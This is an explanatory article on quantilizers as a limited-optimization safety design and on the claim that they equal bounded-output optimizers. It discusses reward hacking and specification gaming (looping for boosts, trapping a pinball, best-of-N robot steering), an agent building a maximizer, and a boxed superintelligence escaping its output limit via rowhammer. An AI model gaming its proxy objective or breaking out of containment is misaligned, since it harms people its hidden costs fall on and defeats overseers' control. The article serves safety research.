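# Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with bounded output?

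## What a quantilizer is and what it guarantees

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that picks an action at random from the best few percent of a given distribution, whereas an ordinary optimizer takes the best action it can find. In November 2021, itaibn0, a user of the forum LessWrong, argued that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with bounded output because, up to a constant number of bits, it does as well as a perfect optimizer that must fit its plan into a short string. The inventor of quantilizers had offered them as a way to make powerful AI systems safer, but itaibn0 concluded that the idea is a failure.

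Jessica Taylor invented the quantilizer while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Her 2015 paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", is in the record of a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics, and society held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The design suits limited optimization, meaning tasks where doing somewhat better than a person would is good enough.

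### The trouble with maximizing

Theorists commonly model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer, which takes the available action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility. This is harmless as long as the utility function covers everything people care about. Taylor's abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, describes a hypothetical maximizer that must win money on the stock market and has "no regard for whether it accidentally causes a market crash". It would choose a plan that crashes the market over one that doesn't if the first plan earned a dollar more. The goal as the designers wrote it is the proxy utility, U, and the harm that U leaves out is the hidden cost, c.

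Real systems do this on a small scale. Ryan Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners but never finished the race, because it scored more points by circling through a single boost.

A proxy can fail in this way even if it looks sound in every ordinary case. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example of a text generator with three possible outputs. The proxy score is 60% true acceptability and 40% something irrelevant.

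| Output | Probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy would pass a check against the generator's usual output, since it ranks A above B. But a maximizer picks C, the rarest and worst output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method that trains language models on people's preferences, describes the general problem. A reward model may be accurate on average, but optimization can still concentrate on the outputs it greatly overrates.

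### Picking from the top fraction

Taylor's remedy keeps the proxy U but limits its influence on the agent's choice. It also needs a fraction q, where 0 < q ≤ 1, and a base distribution γ, which gives every action a probability. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected proxy utility and goes down the ranking from the top, adding up their probabilities under γ until the total reaches q. It then draws one action from this top slice, in proportion to γ. It chooses an action a inside the slice with probability γ(a)/q, an action below the slice with probability 0, and an action that straddles the edge with whatever probability remains.

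If γ is the generator in the table, then at q = 0.5 the slice holds all of C and most of A. The quantilizer picks A 96% of the time and C 4%, for an expected acceptability of 0.88. Sampling directly from γ gives 0.74, and the maximizer gives 0.4. At q = 0.1, the share of C rises to 20% and expected acceptability falls to 0.80. At q = 0.02, the slice contains only C, so the quantilizer always picks C, as the maximizer does.

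When q = 1, the slice is all of γ, and the agent imitates γ. As q approaches 0, the agent approaches a maximizer over the actions to which γ gives nonzero probability. At every q, it takes only actions from that set.

The definition leaves the choice of γ to the designer, and the agent's behavior depends heavily on that choice. Taylor suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, which produces what MIRI describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. For example, one way to reduce deaths from cancer is to let more people die of something else first. A human-like γ makes that plan very improbable, so a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it, however well it scores on U.

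People disagree about whether anyone could build a quantilizer. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, the forum's reference entry, treats it as a theoretical tool more than a practical design. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* thinks the engineering is now easy, since one can train a model to imitate people, sample many actions from it, score them, and discard those below the chosen percentile. The sampling is easy if q is not too small, but it is hard to find a γ that deserves trust. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) says that nobody knows how to write one down explicitly, and proposes a language model trained on human text as the nearest substitute.

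### The cost bound

The guarantee takes two lines. For every action a, the quantilizer's probability P(a) satisfies

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Inside the slice the two sides are equal, below it the left side is zero, and the action on the edge gets at most its full share. Now multiply by the hidden cost, which is never negative, and add up over all actions:

Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

A quantilizer takes no action with more than 1/q times its probability under the base distribution γ, so its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of γ. The limit is ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

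Suppose one catastrophe counts as one unit of cost, and acting as γ does has an expected cost of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 then has an expected cost of at most one in a thousand. With q at one in a million, the bound rises to one full catastrophe, which is too weak to be reassuring.

U does not appear in the inequality, so the bound holds however badly the designers wrote the goal, and it covers harms they never thought of. The table shows that the bound can be reached. There, the proxy overrates only output C, by 0.24. The average overrating is 0.0048 under the generator and 0.048 under the 0.1-quantilizer, which is exactly ten times as much, the maximum the bound allows.

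The bound also answers an old objection to satisficing, the policy of accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer may build a maximizer to do its task, since that would meet the threshold. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as an agent that samples its actions directly from γ, and if γ is drawn from human behavior, such an agent would presumably do it very rarely.

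### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that, for a given cap on the factor 1/q, no rule gains more proxy utility than the quantilizer. Suppose the designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative, and they require its expected value to be at most 1/q times its expected value under γ, whatever the cost function is. Then no action a can have a probability above γ(a)/q, because a cost function that put all the harm on that action would break the limit. The quantilizer gains the most proxy utility within these limits by giving the action with the highest proxy utility its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

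Some natural alternatives to quantilizers lack this guarantee. One is to pick the single action that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy utility and resemblance to human behavior. Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, any single action has probability zero under γ, so a rule of this kind has no bound on its losses.

In January 2016 Taylor reinterpreted the design as a defence against Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once people optimize for it. Let V be the true utility, and suppose that the proxy U differs from V by at most k on average over γ, and that an adversary chooses V within that limit. The adversary gains nothing by making V higher than U anywhere, so every error is a hidden cost, and these costs average at most k under γ. A q-quantilizer's expected true utility is then at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q.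 The rule with the best worst case is a quantilizer for some value of q, unless that worst case is worse than doing nothing, in which case the agent should do nothing.

For example, suppose γ spreads its probability evenly over actions with proxy utilities from 0 to 1, and k is 0.02. The top fraction q has an average proxy utility of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − 0.02/q. Pure imitation (q = 1) guarantees 0.48. With a proxy this accurate, the best choice is q = 0.2, which makes the selected actions five times as likely as under γ and guarantees 0.80. At q = 0.02, they are fifty times as likely, and the guarantee falls just below zero.

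*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) found a similar effect in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. A scorer picked the best of N candidate actions, and as N grew, the winner was more and more often one whose score was too high. The paper also tested a softer rule that spreads its choice over several high-scoring candidates. With 75 candidates, the better settings of this rule completed tasks safely about 8 to 9 percentage points more often than the unsteered model, which did so 43.8% of the time. The softest setting lost most of that gain. The rule weights candidates by score and is not strictly a quantilizer, so the experiment is relevant to the trade-off between stronger and weaker selection but does not test the theorem.

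### When hidden effects can also be good

Everything so far assumes that the hidden cost is never negative and that it is small on average under γ. The second assumption allows the people whose behavior γ copies to leave things out of the written goal, as long as they do not often get those same things wrong in practice.

The first assumption is harder to defend. Ordinary human actions have good side effects as well as bad ones, so a base distribution can look harmless on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms. A quantilizer may keep the harms while dropping the benefits. Carey worked out what happens to the guarantee when hidden effects can be good or bad, assuming only that their average under γ is no worse than −k.

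If hidden benefits are at most b, the quantilizer still gives the best guarantee, but the bound worsens by b(1 − q)/q, which is 99b when q = 0.01.

If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating γ exactly keeps the loss bounded. Any other rule must take some action more often than γ does and some other action less often. An adversary can attach a harm to the first action and a benefit to the second, balanced so that they cancel under γ. The rule then gets more of the harm and less of the benefit than γ does, so the adversary can make its loss arbitrarily large by scaling both up.

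If losses have a ceiling L and benefits have none, quantilizing is again the wrong choice. A maximizer is guaranteed at least the highest proxy utility minus L, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the average proxy utility minus k. Whichever guarantee is higher is at least as good as that of any strategy in between. A quantilizer with q below 1 never takes some of the actions in γ, so an adversary can put all the benefits on those actions and a loss of L on every action the quantilizer might take. The quantilizer then loses the full L, as the maximizer does, but gets less proxy utility.

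So the case for quantilizing applies to tasks where surprises are mostly bad. That seems to describe a narrow job with a competent human to copy, but it fits poorly for an agent whose actions affect a whole economy. MIRI concedes that quantilizers behave badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility and, separately, in repeated games.

Carey also ran three small experiments, each with a flawed proxy. In Mountain Car the proxy rewarded being far to the right, in Hopper it rewarded leaning forward, and in Video Pinball it was the game score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, the maximizer exploited the proxy and did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games.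 The Pinball result is awkward because Pinball is the only one of these games where the guarantee applies. However, there were only 380 recorded Pinball games to learn from, and the top 1% of those is about four games.

### Counting selection in bits

The factor 1/q is easier to compare with other limits on an agent on a logarithmic scale. An agent's bits of selection are the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which it makes any action more likely than γ does. A q-quantilizer has at most log2(1/q) bits, which is one bit at q = 0.5 and about ten at q = 0.001. The maximizer in the table makes output C fifty times more likely, which is 5.6 bits. The expected hidden cost of an agent with n bits of selection is at most 2^n times that of γ.

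Counting in bits has a precedent in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky takes the probability that a random draw would produce an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, and computes its negative base-2 logarithm. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores two bits. This measures how high an outcome ranks, whereas bits of selection measure how far an agent departs from γ, and two agents that reach equally good outcomes can depart from γ by very different amounts. itaibn0's argument compares a quantilizer with q = 2^-n to an optimizer whose output is limited to about n bits.

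## The argument that a quantilizer equals an optimizer with limited output

itaibn0's LessWrong post of 16 November 2021 has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A quantilizer and a perfect optimizer with limited output do equally well on any goal, up to a constant number of bits.
2. People at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and were generally not satisfied with that.
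3. So quantilizers are a failure.

The equivalence is a mathematical claim, and itaibn0 sketched a proof of it. One can check the proof without deciding whether a limit on output would make an AI safe.

### What the equivalence claims

A bounded-output optimizer always picks the best strategy it can specify in at most n bits. A fixed decoder, such as a computer that runs the string as a program, turns the string into behavior. itaibn0 claims that there is a "reasonably-sized constant", here called k, such that for every n and every goal:

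- an optimizer with n + k bits of output does at least as well as a 2^-n-quantilizer, and
- a 2^-(n+k)-quantilizer does at least as well as an optimizer with n bits of output.

A few bits of slack allow a wide range of values for q. If k is 5, for example, an optimizer with 20 bits does at least as well as a quantilizer that draws from the top 1 in 33,000 strategies, and no better than one that draws from the top 1 in 34 million.

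The post defines a quantilizer in terms of a proportion of all strategies, without a separate base distribution. Below, γ is whatever distribution one has in mind when calling a strategy "random".

itaibn0 also assumes a rich encoding, in which a string can specify a strategy by giving a computer program that outputs it. A robot that swings a hammer the same way a million times carries out a very long series of motor commands, but a short program can produce the whole series. The program can also enter through the environment. For instance, the strategy might be to walk to a computer, type in the program, and attach whatever equipment it needs.

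The equivalence fails without this assumption. Suppose a full strategy for the robot is a million bits of motor commands, and the optimizer outputs those commands directly. An optimizer limited to ten bits of output could barely move an arm, but a 2^-10-quantilizer would still pick a complete strategy.

### Why a quantilizer can match the optimizer

Let s be the best strategy that an n-bit optimizer can specify, and suppose that γ gives s a probability of at least 2^-(n+k). Then the strategies at least as good as s, which include s itself, have a total probability of at least 2^-(n+k). A 2^-(n+k)-quantilizer samples only from the top 2^-(n+k) of γ's probability, with strategies ranked from best to worst, so every strategy it draws is at least as good as s.

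Ties do not undermine the argument. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the probability among strategies tied at the edge of the slice in proportion to their probability under the base distribution, and tied strategies have the same score anyway.

It is hard to show that γ gives every n-bit strategy enough probability. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) strings of at most n bits, so if these were the only strategies and all were equally likely, the best would have probability above 2^-(n+1), and k = 1 would be enough. But γ also covers longer strategies. If every string of up to 1,000 bits is equally likely, any particular 10-bit string has probability about 2^-1001. A quantilizer would need a q that small to be sure of matching a 10-bit optimizer, which would make it a maximizer for practical purposes.

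A bias toward short strings helps only if the probability of each length falls slowly enough as length increases. If γ gives length n a probability of 2^-n and then picks a random string of that length, each n-bit string has a probability of 2^-2n, and the quantilizer needs n extra bits, which is not a constant. If γ instead gives length n a probability of 1/(n(n+1)), the quantilizer needs log2(n(n+1)) extra bits, which is about 7 when n is 10 and 20 when n is 1,000.

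A prefix-free encoding, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, removes this gap. A decoder can read coin flips one at a time and stop as soon as they complete a codeword. If four strategies have the codewords 0, 10, 110, and 111, coin flips produce them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and 1/8. If 110 is the best strategy, a 1/8-quantilizer always picks it, just as a 3-bit optimizer would.

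The same holds when the codewords are programs. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) describe a machine that tosses a coin whenever it needs the next bit of its program. It outputs x with probability at least 2^-K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x. If γ is this machine's output distribution and the optimizer uses the same machine as its decoder, then k is zero.

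In a later comment, itaibn0 stated the condition more simply, as a requirement that about 1 in 2^n of all random strategies carry out any given strategy that takes n bits to specify. This can be true even if γ is uniform over very long strings. Some strings might begin with instructions to type an n-bit program into another computer and then switch the agent off, so the rest of the string has no effect. If the instructions for typing and switching off take t bits, the first n + t bits are fixed and the others are free. A fraction 2^-(n+t) of all strings then carries out the program, and k is t. itaibn0 also suggested that a random strategy might consist mostly of motions that cancel out, leaving a few directed ones that add up to the n-bit strategy.

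### Why the optimizer can match a quantilizer

Now the optimizer has to find a strategy as good as a draw from the top 2^-n of γ. Each strategy in that slice may be unlikely. With n = 10, the slice could consist of 2^90 strategies with a probability of 2^-100 each. Naming a particular one would take about 100 bits, but the optimizer can use any of them.

itaibn0's solution is a numbered list. A fixed pseudo-random generator, which is a program that produces random-looking output from a fixed starting point, draws a sequence of strategies from γ. The optimizer outputs the number of the first one that lies in the top slice, and the decoder runs the generator up to that number and carries out the strategy it finds there.

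For n = 10, each entry has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in the slice. The first entry in the slice comes at position 1,024 on average, and a somewhat longer list almost certainly contains one.

| Length of index | Entries on the list | Chance of no hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 37% |
| 11 bits | 2,048 | 14% |
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 1.8% |
| 13 bits | 8,192 | 0.03% |
| 14 bits | 16,384 | 0.00001% |

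Each extra bit doubles the number of entries, which squares the chance of failure. With 8 × 1,024 entries, that chance is about e^-8, so in practice 13 bits are enough, plus a constant number of bits for the generator and the instruction to carry out the chosen entry. An optimizer with this much output can specify the first hit or some other strategy, so the strategy it chooses is at least as good as the first hit.

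Information theorists use almost the same procedure to send a random sample in a short message. *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding* (Hill, Alajaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the sender and receiver share a list of samples from one distribution, and the sender wants the receiver to get a sample from another, the target. The sender goes down the list, accepting each entry with a probability proportional to how many times likelier it is under the target than under the list's distribution, and sends the position of the first accepted entry. If the list comes from γ and the target is a 2^-n-quantilizer, the sender accepts everything inside the slice and nothing below it. The position sent averages 2^n, and the accepted entry has exactly the quantilizer's distribution.

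*Greedy Poisson Rejection Sampling* (2023) gives a formula for the entropy of that number, which is a lower limit on the average length of any code for it. For n = 10 the entropy is 11.44 bits. *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (Flamich, Hill and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the shortest possible average message for problems of this kind. If goals vary so much that the quantilizer's choices, averaged over all of them, reproduce γ, the minimum is between n and about n + 2.44 bits, so a better scheme could not save much. itaibn0's figure of n bits plus a constant is therefore about right for an agent that has to reproduce a quantilizer's behavior exactly.

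This argument leaves out computing time. The search takes about a thousand draws for 10 bits and a billion for 30, but itaibn0's perfect optimizer does it with no computation. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn objects to quantilizers because they need a lot of computation to gain a few bits of optimization over their base distribution.

### Where the proof falls short of the claim

Apart from the role of the encoding, itaibn0's post does not discuss the problems below.

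The proof compares scores on the proxy utility U and leaves out hidden costs. Suppose the top slice contains 1,000 equally likely strategies, of which 999 are harmless and score 100, while one causes a disaster and scores 101. The quantilizer scores 100.001 on average and picks the disastrous strategy 0.1% of the time. An optimizer that can specify the disastrous strategy always picks it, so its score is less than 1% higher but it is 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster.

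Any limit on the optimizer's hidden cost has to come from γ. If γ gives the optimizer's choice a probability of at least 2^-(n+k), the hidden cost of that choice is at most 2^(n+k) times the average under γ, which is the quantilizer's bound at q = 2^-(n+k). An optimizer confined to the numbered list returns the best of 8,192 samples, so its expected hidden cost, averaged over random lists, is at most 8,192 times that of γ. It also stays fairly close to γ as measured by the average log2 of the factor by which an agent makes its choices likelier. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) quotes a bound for best-of-n sampling that limits this average to 11.6 bits for 8,192 samples, compared with 10 bits for the quantilizer. But a rich encoding also lets the optimizer choose programs that are not on the list.

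Even on proxy utility alone, the list matches the quantilizer only on average. The first hit is a single draw from the top slice, while the quantilizer's score is the mean of the whole slice. When a goal is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare strategies account for most of the mean, a typical draw can score far below the mean. Suppose that, within the top 1 in 1,024, 99.9% of strategies score 1 and 0.1% score a million. The quantilizer's expected score is about 1,001. A list of 8,192 entries has only a 0.8% chance of containing a million-point strategy, so on more than 99% of lists the best available score is 1. Averaged over lists, the optimizer scores about 8,000 and beats the quantilizer, but a real decoder has one generator and therefore one list. The optimizer would need a 23-bit index to be nearly sure of having a million-point strategy on its list, and a longer index if such strategies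 were rarer, so no fixed index length is enough for every case.

This problem affects only the claim that the optimizer can match the quantilizer. The converse needs no averaging, because every draw from the quantilizer is at least as good as the optimizer's choice. The problem also disappears if one measures success by rank, as Yudkowsky does, because every hit is in the top 2^-n.

The words "any goal" are also too strong. An optimizer with 100 bits can specify fewer than 2^101 strategies. If a goal scores each of these 0 and every other strategy 1, the optimizer gets 0. But if γ spreads half its probability evenly over 2^1000 long strategies, nearly all of them score 1, so a quantilizer with any q below about one half gets 1.

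This goal is contrived, because writing it down requires knowing the decoder. For goals chosen without regard to the list, the problem is small. If real coin flips generate a list of 16,384 entries, the chance that it contains a strategy in the top 1/1,024 for every one of a million different goals is at least 88%, so one more bit than before is enough. Hill and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the shared list is random and independent of the message. A pseudo-random list has a short description, which someone could use to define a goal that excludes everything on it. Nobody has proved that a generator can pass every efficient test of randomness, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

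itaibn0 acknowledges that a careless encoding would leave a logarithmic term in place of a constant, and glosses over the details. The term is hard to get rid of if good strategies can lie anywhere among a vast number of long ones. The optimizer then needs about 2^n different strategies within n + k bits to have a good chance of hitting a slice of size 2^-n. For a quantilizer to match this optimizer in turn, γ must give each of those strategies a probability of at least 2^-(n+2k). Together they take up about 2^-2k of the total probability, and each further value of n needs roughly as much again. Since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, covering every n up to 1,000 requires k to be about 5. That is a small correction in bits, though it changes q by a factor of about 32.

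The size of k also depends on the encoding. If one machine can run programs written for another, switching machines lengthens the shortest program for any strategy by at most the length of the interpreter. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that a constant added to program length becomes a constant factor in probability. Theorists usually ignore such constants because they study very long strings, but here n may be only 10. If the decoder has the generator built in, the optimizer needs about 13 bits. If the optimizer has to write out a 50-byte generator, it needs another 400 bits. A 413-bit optimizer then does as well as a 2^-10-quantilizer, but we can infer little from this about a 13-bit one.

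*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a related problem with AIXI, a theoretical model of a universally intelligent agent. AIXI's prior depends on a choice of universal Turing machine. Changing the machine alters the bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a string, only by a constant, but the paper found that a bad choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

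The encoding must also suit γ. Suppose a goal rewards only one strategy, s, which takes n bits to specify. The n-bit optimizer gets the full reward, but a 2^-(n+k)-quantilizer is certain to get it only if γ gives s a probability of at least 2^-(n+k), so k must be at least log2(1/γ(s)) − n. The same k must work for every strategy the optimizer can specify, so if γ gives any of them a probability of zero, no finite k is large enough.

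## Whether the equivalence survives a human base distribution

itaibn0's proof works if γ gives every short program a fair share of probability. But Taylor suggested building γ from human behavior, and people don't choose their actions by feeding coin flips to a computer. The post drew four comments on LessWrong, and most of that short discussion is about which base distribution a quantilizer uses.

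### The coffee robot

One commenter pointed out that a quantilizer can start from any distribution, and compared two for a humanoid robot that makes coffee. If γ consists of random motor inputs, almost every draw leaves the robot twitching on the floor, so q has to be extremely small before the robot does anything useful. The other distribution comes from training the robot on the actions of people who steer it with a joystick. In the example, these people succeed in making coffee about half the time, and a robot that draws from the top 25% of their actions does better than they do.

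According to the commenter, this second robot is technically equivalent to a human imitator combined with a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which the imitator uses as its random seed. Two bits select one of four seeds, so the superintelligence can choose the best of four attempts. Half the attempts in γ succeed, so all four fail one time in 16, and the combination succeeds 93.75% of the time. The 25% quantilizer always succeeds if it ranks attempts by success, because successful attempts more than fill the top quarter. If people succeeded only 10% of the time, the best of four would succeed 34% of the time and the quantilizer 40%. These figures assume that the robot can foresee which attempts will work, since selection would not help if success were pure luck.

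The two designs also have the same limit on hidden cost. For the quantilizer it is 1/q, or four times the human average. For the best of N samples, let a₁, …, a_N be draws from γ, and let C be the average hidden cost of one draw. The cost of the chosen draw is one of the terms in the sum

c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(a_N).

No hidden cost is negative, so the chosen draw's hidden cost is at most the sum over all N draws. The expected value of that sum is N·C, so the expected hidden cost of the choice is at most N·C, which is again four times the human average when N = 4.

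This holds even if the superintelligence wants to cause harm and knows every hidden cost, because the worst it can do is pick the most harmful of four human-like attempts. Another comment noted, however, that the two descriptions imply different internal workings, and that a superintelligence behind a two-bit channel might be more or less likely than a quantilizer to get around the limit by "rowhammer", an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells.

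Selection often does much less damage than the bound allows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the 2026 paper on robot models, includes an analysis in which an imperfect simulator predicted the results of a robot's candidate actions. The selection rule discarded candidates that looked unsafe and took the highest-scoring one left. At the same set of decision points, it chose an action that was actually unsafe 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The best of 75 candidates is also the best of its own group of five, and there are 15 such groups, so by the argument above the number could have risen up to 15-fold. It rose 1.7-fold. Results on individual tasks could be much worse. When the robot had to place a banana, the share of episodes with a safety violation rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, although there were only ten episodes at each setting.

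Another commenter agreed that quantilizers are safe or smart only relative to some base distribution, and asked whether the post assumed a uniform one. itaibn0 did not commit to a distribution, and replied with the 1-in-2^n condition described earlier. That condition is reasonable for random programs but strange to expect of people operating joysticks.

### Building a maximizer

The strategy "build a maximizer and give it the goal" shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose the decoder is a computer with a powerful planning program already installed, and 20 bits are enough to start it on the proxy goal. An optimizer with 20 bits of output will start the planner whenever doing so scores best. If a person at the joystick would start it once in 2^40 attempts (about one in a trillion), a 2^-20-quantilizer over human attempts does so with probability at most 2^-20, about one in a million.

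If no other strategy scores as well as building the maximizer, the quantilizer is sure to match the optimizer only when q is at most 2^-40, so k must be at least 20. People choose some strategies even less often, or never, so no constant k works for all of them. The claim that a quantilizer can match an optimizer therefore fails for a human γ.

This example relies on the installed planner. If the decoder is a bare computer and a maximizer takes 1,000 bits to write, only about one random program in 2^1000 is that maximizer. If people build one far more often, say once in 2^40 attempts, a 2^-40-quantilizer over their behavior could build one every time, while an optimizer with 40 bits of output could not specify one. MIRI expects some protection when γ makes delegating to a maximizer improbable, but that protection lasts only while the probability is small compared with q. A γ based on AI researchers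 would presumably offer less protection than one based on people making coffee.

itaibn0 could reply that human behavior includes some randomness. If one person in a billion would walk the robot over to a computer and type at random, then γ gives every n-bit program a probability of roughly 2^-(n+30), and the equivalence holds with k at about 30. But to match a 10-bit optimizer, the quantilizer would then need q = 2^-40, where Taylor's bound allows a trillion times the human level of hidden cost. Nobody who wanted the guarantee would choose such a q. The reply saves the equivalence as a piece of mathematics, but it doesn't apply to a quantilizer that draws from the top 25% or the top 0.1%.

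### What the decoder has to supply

The claim that an optimizer can match a quantilizer holds up better. The optimizer still outputs a number, and the decoder still looks up the corresponding entry on a list of samples from γ. But the samples are now human-like actions, so something has to generate them. If the optimizer must supply the generator, the constant k includes a full description of a human imitator. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits to describe, and a limit that allows that much output hardly constrains the optimizer.

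In a rich environment, the optimizer may be able to output a shorter description, such as instructions to find recordings of people and train an imitator on them. These instructions might take only thousands of bits, but that is still far more than the ten bits of a 0.001-quantilizer.

If the decoder already contains the imitator, as in the coffee example, k is small again. It is also small in the other direction, because the optimizer can now specify only human-like actions. The best of four draws has a 97% chance of lying outside the top 1/128 of γ, and in that case a 1/128-quantilizer does at least as well. So a quantilizer usually matches an optimizer that has five fewer bits.

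This version of the equivalence favors quantilizers. An optimizer that can only choose a two-bit seed for a human imitator is about as limited as a quantilizer and has a similar bound on expected harm. An optimizer whose two-bit output starts one of four installed programs could be far more dangerous if one of the programs is a planner. The number of output bits therefore does not determine how much harm the output can do.

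### A cost bound relative to random programs

The equivalence also limits the bounded-output optimizer's hidden cost. With a prefix-free encoding and coin flips as γ, the hidden cost of an n-bit choice is at most 2^n times the average for random programs.

Let L be the length of the shortest program that causes a catastrophe. That program alone adds 2^-L catastrophes to the average cost, so the bound is at least one catastrophe once n reaches L. If n is less than L, no catastrophic program fits in the output, so the optimizer can't cause a catastrophe. A designer who knew L would therefore learn nothing from the theorem, and nobody knows how to find L for a rich decoder.

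A second difficulty is that the useful programs may be longer than the dangerous ones. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to write a program that makes coffee in an ordinary way, and 1,000 bits to write a maximizer and tell it to make coffee. As the limit on output rises from zero, the maximizer is the first program to produce any coffee. With human behavior as γ, ordinary coffee-making comes first. If people succeed half the time and cause a disaster once in a million attempts, one bit of selection is enough to get coffee reliably, while it takes at least 20 bits for the expected number of disasters to reach one. A human γ is valuable because it leaves this gap between useful and dangerous amounts of selection.

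### Learning the base distribution from people

In practice, designers would have to learn γ from examples. Carey's three 2019 experiments did this on a small scale. Carey ranked recorded games by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to predict the player's moves in those games. The top fraction must contain at least one game, so the number of recorded games limits how many bits of selection are possible.

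| Task | Recorded games | Games in the top 1% | Maximum bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 9 | 9.8 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 38 | 11.9 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 4 | 8.6 |

Carey tested quantilizers with q at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, and 0.01. A smaller q raised the proxy score in Mountain Car and Hopper but had no clear effect in Pinball. Carey notes that the guarantee may fail because the recordings are only a sample of what people would do and the network only approximates the top q fraction.

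The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but this result does not test the guarantee. The players could push each joint forward, push it back, or leave it alone, whereas the trained agent moved each joint by the average of the network's predictions. It could therefore make movements that no player could have made, and Taylor's bound does not cover actions with zero probability under γ. The result is still evidence that copying better games can help.

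A more accurate imitator could create the opposite problem. One forum commenter observed that a very good model of a person might be almost certain what that person will do, which leaves a quantilizer little to choose from. If the model gives one action a probability of 0.99, a 0.25-quantilizer picks something better at most 4% of the time. Someone replied with a suggestion to vary the circumstances, such as by predicting what the person would do if the room were slightly warmer, or after thinking of some random words. Some of the resulting variety is unhelpful, and the person who suggested it conceded that changing the temperature would lead to worse decisions about whether to wear a jacket.

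Language models have plenty of variety, but prompting them removes much of the guarantee. Carey has pointed out that a prompted model behaves like a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written the prompt. If that probability is 1 in 10^20, the prompt can make a piece of text up to 10^20 times likelier, which is 66 bits of selection before anyone ranks the outputs. Jermyn warns in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that the rarest samples may not be human-like. A model that generates many plans from "extremely capable" people might eventually imitate a deceptive AI that is pretending to be such a person.

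### Simple strategies that no person would choose

The best reply a defender of itaibn0 can give is a mathematical counterpart to Jermyn's worry. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a certain ideal imitator gives simple but non-human strategies enough probability for an optimizer to exploit.

Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but an imitator assigns pressing it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it had too little training data to rule this out. If the proxy ranks pressing the button highest, a 0.001-quantilizer presses it every time. Taylor's bound still holds relative to the imitator, but people want a bound relative to the person being imitated, whose probability of pressing the button is zero.

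The imitator in the proof is Bayesian. It considers every theory of the person's behavior that a computer program can express, and gives a theory that takes L bits to write a starting weight of 2^-L. It then adjusts the weights as it watches the person act. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any theory, and pick a simple event that has never happened.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and afterwards predicts near-perfect pursuit of the proxy goal.
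3. Up to now the two theories have made identical predictions, so no amount of observation has favored one over the other. If the variant takes Δ more bits to write, it keeps at least 2^-Δ times the weight of the original.
4. This is true of every theory, so when the event happens, the near-optimal strategy has a share of about 2^-Δ in the imitator's predictions.

The length Δ includes a description of the goal, a description of the event, a number that depends on how well the imitator has predicted events so far, and a small constant for the planning code. It does not include the amount of training data. More data makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

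Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for agents with a limit on KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability for its choice and the base distribution's. Taylor's optimality result extends the theorem to quantilizers. After the event, the near-optimal strategy makes no course of action more than about 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does. A quantilizer with q = 2^-Δ gains at least as much proxy utility as any other agent that stays within that factor, including the near-optimal strategy.

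This restores the half of the equivalence that a human γ breaks, at least in unprecedented situations. But a program that describes a goal, recognizes a new event, and searches for a plan probably takes hundreds of bits or more, and a 0.001-quantilizer has only ten. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for quantilizing very hard, but a much smaller one for the coffee robot.

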